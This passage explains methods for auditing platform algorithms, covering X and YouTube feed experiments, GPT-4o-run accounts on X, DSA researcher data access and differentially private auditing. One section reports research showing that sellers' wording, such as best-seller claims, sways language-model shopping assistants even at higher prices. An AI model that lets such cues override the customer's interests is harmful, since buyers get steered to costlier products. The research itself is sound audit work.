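Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's ranked feed shifted people's views in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not shift them back. Neither change significantly affected people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party. They also found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts, which led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the time-ordered feed. An auditor who only tested switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political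 effect.

The explanation is plausible, but the people on the left of the table had chosen time order, while the others had mostly kept X's default setting. The two groups may simply react differently. Self-reported compliance was also only 85%, which probably makes the effects look smaller than they were.

Researchers can now also reorder a feed themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people, without removing any. According to Northeastern University, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale,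 and those who saw more felt about two points cooler.

Stray, Baker, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and their co-authors (2026) ran a larger experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They built a browser extension that could add posts as well as reorder them, and randomly gave each participant one of five new rankings or the platform's own. The control group's posts passed through the same server, so any delay this caused would affect every group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. This can bias the results if people who dislike a particular ranking are more likely to leave.

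These experiments can show how a ranking affects people, which auditors of Google's political results couldn't learn by observing searches and clicks. They reveal less about why a platform ranks posts as it does. They also don't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed, because politicians and other users might then write different posts.

### What YouTube recommends and what people choose

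If someone watches increasingly extreme videos on YouTube, its recommendations may be leading them to those videos, or they may be looking for them. Records of real viewing don't show what people would have watched without recommendations. A bot that always clicks on the top recommendation shows where the algorithm leads, but not whether a real person would have moved on to more extreme videos without it.

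Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined panel data with bots in early 2023. They took viewing histories from a panel of American computer users and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot, the control, then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three, which the researchers call counterfactual bots, followed recommendations instead. One always took the top sidebar recommendation, another picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

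In a made-up case, YouTube channels have scores from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). A person's next 60 videos average 0.20, while a bot following the sidebar recommendations averages 0.12. The researchers attribute the difference of 0.08 to the person's preferences. If the bot had instead averaged 0.30, that would be evidence that YouTube pushes people further right than they would otherwise go.

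The researchers used 125 histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels, and repeated each test two or three times because identical bots don't get identical recommendations. For people with centrist tastes, the bots' viewing differed little from the person's. For far-right viewers, all three rules led the bots to more moderate videos than the person watched, and the gap grew with the amount of far-right material the person had watched. The same was true in a smaller test with far-left viewers.

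This is good evidence that blindly following YouTube's recommendations in 2023 did not, on average, lead viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence that people's own preferences explain what they watch. The real histories dated from 2021 and 2022, when people were using YouTube with recommendations on, so the control bot's path already included videos that YouTube had suggested. The effect the researchers attribute to preference is therefore the difference between ordinary use and blindly following recommendations.

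The experiment also covered computers but not phones, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. It gave every video on a channel the same score, just as audits of Google's political results scored every page on a website alike. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the finding can't settle whether earlier fears were justified.

### AI agents on X

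Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 AI-run accounts for their audit of X but used only 826, because the others failed X's verification at sign-up. Each account was scheduled for four sessions a day on the ranked For You feed and four on the time-ordered Following feed, for just over three weeks from election day in November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o read every post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

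For each account, the researchers calculated the share of each kind of post in both feeds, then averaged these shares across accounts so that the busiest accounts did not dominate. If one account's feed has 100 toxic posts out of 1,000 and another's has one out of 100, pooling all the posts gives 9.2%, while averaging the two accounts gives 5.5%.

The next table shows how much more common each kind of post was in the For You feed than in the Following feed.

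| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

X showed more right-leaning posts to accounts on both sides, so matching users' views can't be the only explanation. Toxic posts increased a lot in relative terms, but only from about 4% of the feed to between 5% and 6%. The reductions of 1.4%, 4.0% and 6.1% could be due to chance.

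The Following feed again needs care as a baseline, because X partly shaped it. Before the experiment, the agents chose whom to follow from a list that X suggested, and they followed only 13 more authors over the whole period. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the agents did not follow, so the figures measure the whole effect of changing feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

The tests of displayed age, gender and location show why it matters to correct for running many tests. Averaged over all personas, two of 18 effects had p-values below 0.05. Accounts that displayed an older age got more toxic posts (p = 0.031), and accounts that displayed a more urban state got fewer polarising ones (p = 0.024). Neither effect came close to passing the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the researchers used to limit the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.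 The correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/18, or about 0.0028, the next with twice that, and so on.

The traits may still matter for particular kinds of user. Of 252 effects for individual personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 13. Some pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. Tests of all the effects together also rejected the hypothesis that traits made no difference. However, the audit had at most 20 accounts in each group, too few to identify reliably which of the 26 effects are real, and the researchers call this part exploratory.

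### Do sock puppets tell us anything about real users?

*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* argues that without a comparison with real users, nobody can know whether an effect found with sock puppets exists outside the experiment. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that automated accounts have the advantage of showing how an algorithm behaves when no real person's habits obscure it.

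*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) provides some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Its researchers spent five months repeating earlier sock puppet studies, three years after the originals, and got significantly different results. They also obtained the data TikTok held on their accounts, which suggested that the algorithm may have ignored some of the bots' deliberate actions. Following a creator on TikTok's website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts, so an auditor who reports that following has no effect on the feed might have tested a feature that wasn't working. Solarova's accounts also used the website, but something they did clearly changed their feeds.

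AI agents behave less mechanically than older scripts, though not necessarily like people. Morosini's agents opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked 6%. They judged each post with no memory of the previous one, so seeing a subject repeatedly could not make them less likely to engage with it. The researchers checked that agents in different groups reacted to posts about equally often (62.5% to 63.7%) and stayed active for about the same number of days. These checks support comparing the groups, but they don't show that the agents resembled real users.

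Morosini and colleagues reply that agents only need to behave consistently and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds. If GPT-4o reads replies too often, they argue, it will do so at every displayed age, and the bias will cancel out. That works if the bias adds the same amount to both groups. But their results suggest that X's response to age depends on how the account behaves, in which case unrealistic behaviour could change the size or even the direction of the effect.

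The real users in Milli's study saw more anger and partisanship in Twitter's ranked feed, and Gauthier's team found more conservative posts in real users' feeds. Tests with AI agents found the same tendencies in late 2024. The studies took place at different times and measured different things, so they agree only on the direction of these effects, but that agreement makes it unlikely that the agents' odd habits produced their main findings.

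Sock puppets are therefore most useful for showing that a platform responds to something, not for estimating how many people this affects. Bots that replay real histories come closer to real users, and auditors could test how close by asking volunteers to donate their viewing histories and current feeds. They could then train several bots on each history and check whether the volunteer's feed differs from the bots' feeds by more than the bots' feeds differ from one another.

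### AI shopping assistants

An AI shopping assistant also ranks products, but the customer may see only its final choice. Sellers can try to influence that choice through what they write about their products. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this influence in monetary terms in *A Cue's Hidden Price*.

Researchers showed a language model two products with the same price, specifications and customer ratings, and asked which it would recommend. One description had an extra sentence, such as a claim about how well the product sells. They raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The sentence's value is the price increase at that point. For example, if the model chose the product in 70% of trials at a 12% increase and 40% at an 18% increase, a straight line between those two points would cross 50% at a 16% increase.

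Across seven models, they ran 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o and headphones.

| Sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price increase that cancels it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
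| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the rival's said that 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

An audit at equal prices would have found no difference between the first two sentences, although one is worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones and the other less than $3. It would also have ranked the last two in the wrong order. Strong sales may be a sign of quality, so the model's response to them isn't necessarily irrational. But the last row compares two ways of stating the same fact, so only the wording can explain that result.

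The order of the products also influenced the models. GPT-4o picked the first one in 56% of trials, and a small Llama model did so in about 97%. The researchers put each product first equally often, so that order would not favour either sentence. But a model that always picks the first product will then choose each one half the time, which looks like indifference, so they left the small Llama model out of their comparisons between models.

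A high figure can also mean that a model gives little weight to price. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o recommended the more expensive one about 1% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro 44% of the time. Nova Micro kept choosing the best-selling headphones even at more than double the price. Auditors need to test for price sensitivity in this way before they compare models.

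The exact percentages are uncertain. Each condition used only six pairs of products, and the value of the best-seller sentence ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs. Rewording the question changed some results by up to eight points. Real assistants also search among many products and read reviews, and newer models may respond differently from GPT-4o.

The trials gave the assistants no information about the customer beyond what they wanted to buy, so they can't show whether an assistant steers some people towards more expensive products. An auditor could test this by giving assistants different customers' purchase histories, offering them the same two products, and comparing the price increase at which each assistant changes its recommendation. Repeating the test with the same history would show how much the results vary by chance.

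## What access do outside auditors have?

The table compares five ways an auditor could get evidence on whether Facebook shows a job ad to fewer women than men, and why.

| Route | What it can show | What stays hidden | Who can close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sock puppets | Whether an account set to "female" gets the ad less often | Whether the same happens to real women | The platform, by detecting and banning the accounts |
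| The advertiser's own reports | How many men and women saw an ad the auditor bought | The platform's predictions, rivals' bids and other people's ads | The platform, by rejecting the ads or reporting less |
| Data donation | Which ads real volunteers received | What everyone else received, and the cause | The platform, by changing its pages or threatening to sue; volunteers, by leaving |
| Public ad libraries | Which ads ran and sometimes who saw them | Who could have seen them, and what rivals bid | The platform, unless a law requires the library |
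| Data supplied under a legal duty | Potentially the predictions themselves | Whatever the regulator or court does not order | Regulators, courts and legislators; the platform can also delay |

A platform can make some audits harder or impossible by leaving details out of its reports. For example, Imana and colleagues could read an audience's gender from Facebook's reports but had to infer it on LinkedIn.

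Platforms have also withdrawn access they once offered voluntarily. In 2023, X ended free access to its research API, an interface through which programs request data. Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### Is it a crime to break a website's rules?

Most platforms' terms of service forbid false accounts, scraping or both. A platform can close the account of an auditor who breaks these terms, or sue for breach of contract. American auditors also had reason to fear prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access, and a prosecutor could argue that anyone who breaks a website's terms does this.

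In 2016, four researchers and a media organisation challenged the law in the case that became *Sandvig v. Barr*. Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios had helped write the 2014 paper that set out the five audit designs, and Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson had audited Uber. Mislove and Wilson wanted to post fictitious job seekers and vacancies on recruitment websites to test for discrimination. The plaintiffs argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the government from punishing such research.

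In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He reasoned that otherwise every website owner could decide what counts as a crime. Because the planned research was legal under the act, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the First Amendment question. Other courts did not have to follow the ruling.

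The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reasons. But the court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms, and gave fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites as an example. This policy covers many sock puppet audits, but a later administration could withdraw it.

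Auditors still risk civil suits. An appeals court found in 2022 that hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not violated the computer-misuse law. A lower court then held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed. Even a failed suit can cost a small group a lot in legal fees.

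### How Facebook shut out the Ad Observatory

Researchers who use data donation don't need false accounts, but the platform can still act against them. In 2020, Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University started the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why it had targeted them. Facebook's public ad library did not include that explanation.

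In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the team stop. It disabled the researchers' accounts on 3 August 2021, when about 16,000 people had installed the extension. Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order required the company to act.

The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names already appear on their ads. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. The FTC also rejected Facebook's explanation. Samuel Levine, then acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

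The extension ran in volunteers' browsers, beyond Facebook's direct control. But the researchers needed their Facebook accounts to download data from the ad library and to use CrowdTangle, so the ban cut them off from both. A platform can also disrupt an extension without banning anyone. In January 2019, Facebook changed the code of its pages, which stopped ProPublica's ad-collecting tool from working.

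### What does European law require?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires some of this access. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission enforces these rules, and its list of the services they cover includes Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Amazon and Booking.com. It added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

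Article 39 of the act requires each of these services to keep its ads in a public, searchable repository while they run and for a year afterwards. Each entry must include the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached. Auditors can use these details to find out that an employer chose to target men, but not to establish that the platform skewed an ad aimed at everyone, because the act does not require a breakdown of the audience by gender or race. Meta's library shows age and gender for ads in the EU, but other advertisers' bids could explain a lopsided audience there.

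Each service must also pay for an independent audit every year. These auditors can inspect internal documents and systems, so they are not outside auditors in the sense used here. Like the reviewer in the Meta settlement, they are paid by the company they examine, but they can still find against it. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, rejecting the company's reasons for not checking every visitor's age.

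Scott and Jahangir caution that such reports assess companies' compliance with the act but do not establish whether users are safe. It is also unclear how well the auditors test algorithms, and Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, describes their methods as underexplored. Solarova and colleagues, a team that includes Srba, argue that documents and managers' assurances cannot show that a recommendation system is compliant, because its behaviour keeps changing. For example, an auditor who reads that TikTok does not profile minors for ads would still need to test the feed.

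### Public data and internal data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include discrimination and harm to minors. One of them, Article 40(12), lets researchers at universities and non-profit groups apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that in the first year platforms stalled requests, used inconsistent forms and supplied poor data.

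Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researcher and then orders the platform to hand over the data. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, does most of this work because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

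The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists the conditions for access on its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, publish their results free of charge, and show that the data they request is necessary and proportionate. A newsroom such as ProPublica would probably not qualify as a research organisation, although journalists carried out several of the best-known audits. Researchers must apply separately for each platform but don't have to be based in the EU, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

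Bruns reports that researchers have asked for records of companies' own experiments. These records could show whether a company assigned customers to different prices at random, which auditors of online prices often had to guess. But Expedia and Instacart are not on the Commission's list, so Article 40 would not help with either.

### How much access have researchers obtained?

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that nobody had yet obtained access. Weller said in mid-September that regulators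 had still not approved any requests, after several rounds of questions to applicants.

Some of the delay may be because the procedure is new. Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen. The act requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns calls those published so far superficial.

The Commission has made more progress on public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the act. According to EU Reporter, the decision covered X's ad repository, its obstruction of researchers and its misleading blue checkmarks. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that, under the decision, a platform may not set prices that restrict research, reject applicants because of their affiliation or location, or use its terms to ban eligible researchers from scraping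 public data. An auditor studying systemic risks in the EU may therefore be free to scrape public data, even though an American platform could sue over the same scraping in the US.

X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act includes free data for eligible researchers, faster screening and a more searchable ad repository. The Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The European Commission accepted it after clarifying several points, and announced in July 2026 that X had six months, until January 2027, to carry it out (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

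Other platforms have faced similar complaints. In December 2025, TikTok made binding commitments to show ads in full in its repository and update it more quickly. The Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had obstructed researchers' access to public data, but its list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no fine against either company. The list includes two fines larger than X's, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress, both shopping platforms. The AliExpress fine concerned illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

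### Asking the platform to run the test

Researchers could learn more from a platform's predictions than from its old records if they could choose what it predicts. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann proposed a way to let researchers choose, which they call platform-supported auditing.

The auditor first chooses an audience and the test content, such as the Domino's and Instacart job ads. The platform runs both ads through the model that predicts how relevant each ad is to each user, without showing the ads to anyone. It then sorts the scores by group, for example by gender, adds random noise to protect individuals and returns the totals. The auditor compares the groups. In the paper's main example, the auditor tests whether qualified people in each group are equally likely to get a high score.

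On Meta's platforms, access to the scores would let auditors measure the estimated action rate directly, whereas paired ads only let them infer its influence. But auditors could not tell from the scores alone who would see an ad, because that also depends on bids and budgets.

### What does the noise cost?

The noise protects individuals, whose scores could otherwise be worked out from exact totals. If an auditor requests totals for 1,000 women and then for the same women without Ann, the difference is Ann's score. The proposal prevents this with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The platform or regulator sets ε (epsilon), and a smaller value means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105.

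Suppose the platform reports how many of 1,000 women have a high score, and the true figure is about half. One person can change this count by at most 1, so the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 people, or 1.4 percentage points, when ε is 0.1. The ordinary sampling error for 1,000 people is 1.6 points, and together they come to 2.1. The auditor would need about 1,525 women to bring the total error back to 1.6 points.

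The same 14 people would amount to 14 percentage points in a group of 100, enough to hide almost any realistic skew, but only 0.14 points in a group of 10,000. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) also recommends differential privacy for research access, but acknowledges that the noise can obscure small but meaningful effects in minority populations. An auditor could measure skew between men and women fairly precisely but learn little about Native American users in one city.

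Imana and colleagues calculate that, for their own fairness test, protecting privacy multiplies the number of people an audit needs by about four with typical settings (from 10,000 to about 40,000, for example), and by 6.34 at most. This increase is feasible on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, particularly as the auditor is not paying for ads.

Repeated questions weaken the guarantee, however, because the noise averages out. Each auditor would therefore get a fixed privacy budget. Ten questions at ε = 0.1 use up a budget of 1, and asking 100 questions within the same budget means ten times as much noise in each answer. Auditors would therefore benefit from deciding in advance what they want to test.

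### Trusting the company under audit

An auditor who buys ads can see how the platform delivers them, but one who receives scores from the platform has to trust that they come from the model it actually uses. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a platform could similarly give auditors scores from a fairer model than the one it uses. The platform also controls the labels for race and gender, which may be guesses.

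Imana and colleagues assume that the platform, under legal pressure, follows the procedure honestly. Auditors could partly check this by buying a few paired ads and seeing whether the audiences differ in the way the scores predict. A large mismatch would need explaining, though it might result from rival advertisers' bids rather than dishonesty by the platform.

*The Accountability Paradox* presents a design but does not test it on a live platform. It estimates that a major platform would need six to twelve months of engineering work to offer differentially private queries, and notes that Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau already use the technique. It describes the main obstacle as institutional. Article 40 might help, but it gives researchers access to data, and it is unclear whether a regulator could use it to make a platform score new content.

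### Who bears the cost of an audit?

Auditors of ad delivery have to pay the company they are investigating. Imana and colleagues spent close to $5,000 on their job ads, and the audit of political ads on Facebook cost up to $13,000. These costs discourage auditors from running the repeated experiments needed to detect small effects.

The ads also reach real people. An ad for a real vacancy does little harm and may help someone. Paying to promote colleges that have faced legal action over deceptive marketing, as the 2024 education audit did, is harder to defend because someone who saw the ad might have enrolled. The researchers had to run some of these ads to test how Meta delivers them, but they could limit the harm by keeping the audience as small as the statistics allow. The risk to people who see the ads is another argument for a method that returns scores without showing anyone an ad.

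Other audits impose on people who never agreed to take part. Hannak and colleagues booked hotel rooms and later cancelled them, which may have made the rooms unavailable to travellers for a time. The AI-run accounts on X liked people's posts and followed them, and those people had no way of knowing that a program ran the accounts. Auditors can reduce this interference by having their accounts only watch, but the platform then has less activity to respond to.

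Volunteers can agree to the risks of an audit only if someone explains those risks to them. A browser extension may record other people's posts as well as the volunteer's own feed, and a company may later identify participants, as Uber did with Consumer Reports' volunteers. In the experiment that reordered X feeds, researchers deliberately showed some people more political hostility, which made them feel slightly colder towards the other party.

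Deceiving the platform is easier to justify. A company that knew which accounts belonged to auditors could treat them differently, so asking permission would undermine the audit. American law has long tolerated similar deception in housing. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a black tester could sue after an agent falsely told her that no flats were available, even though she had never intended to rent one.

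Auditors can still disclose their work to the company after collecting the data, as Chen, Mislove and Wilson did when they sent Uber their logs.
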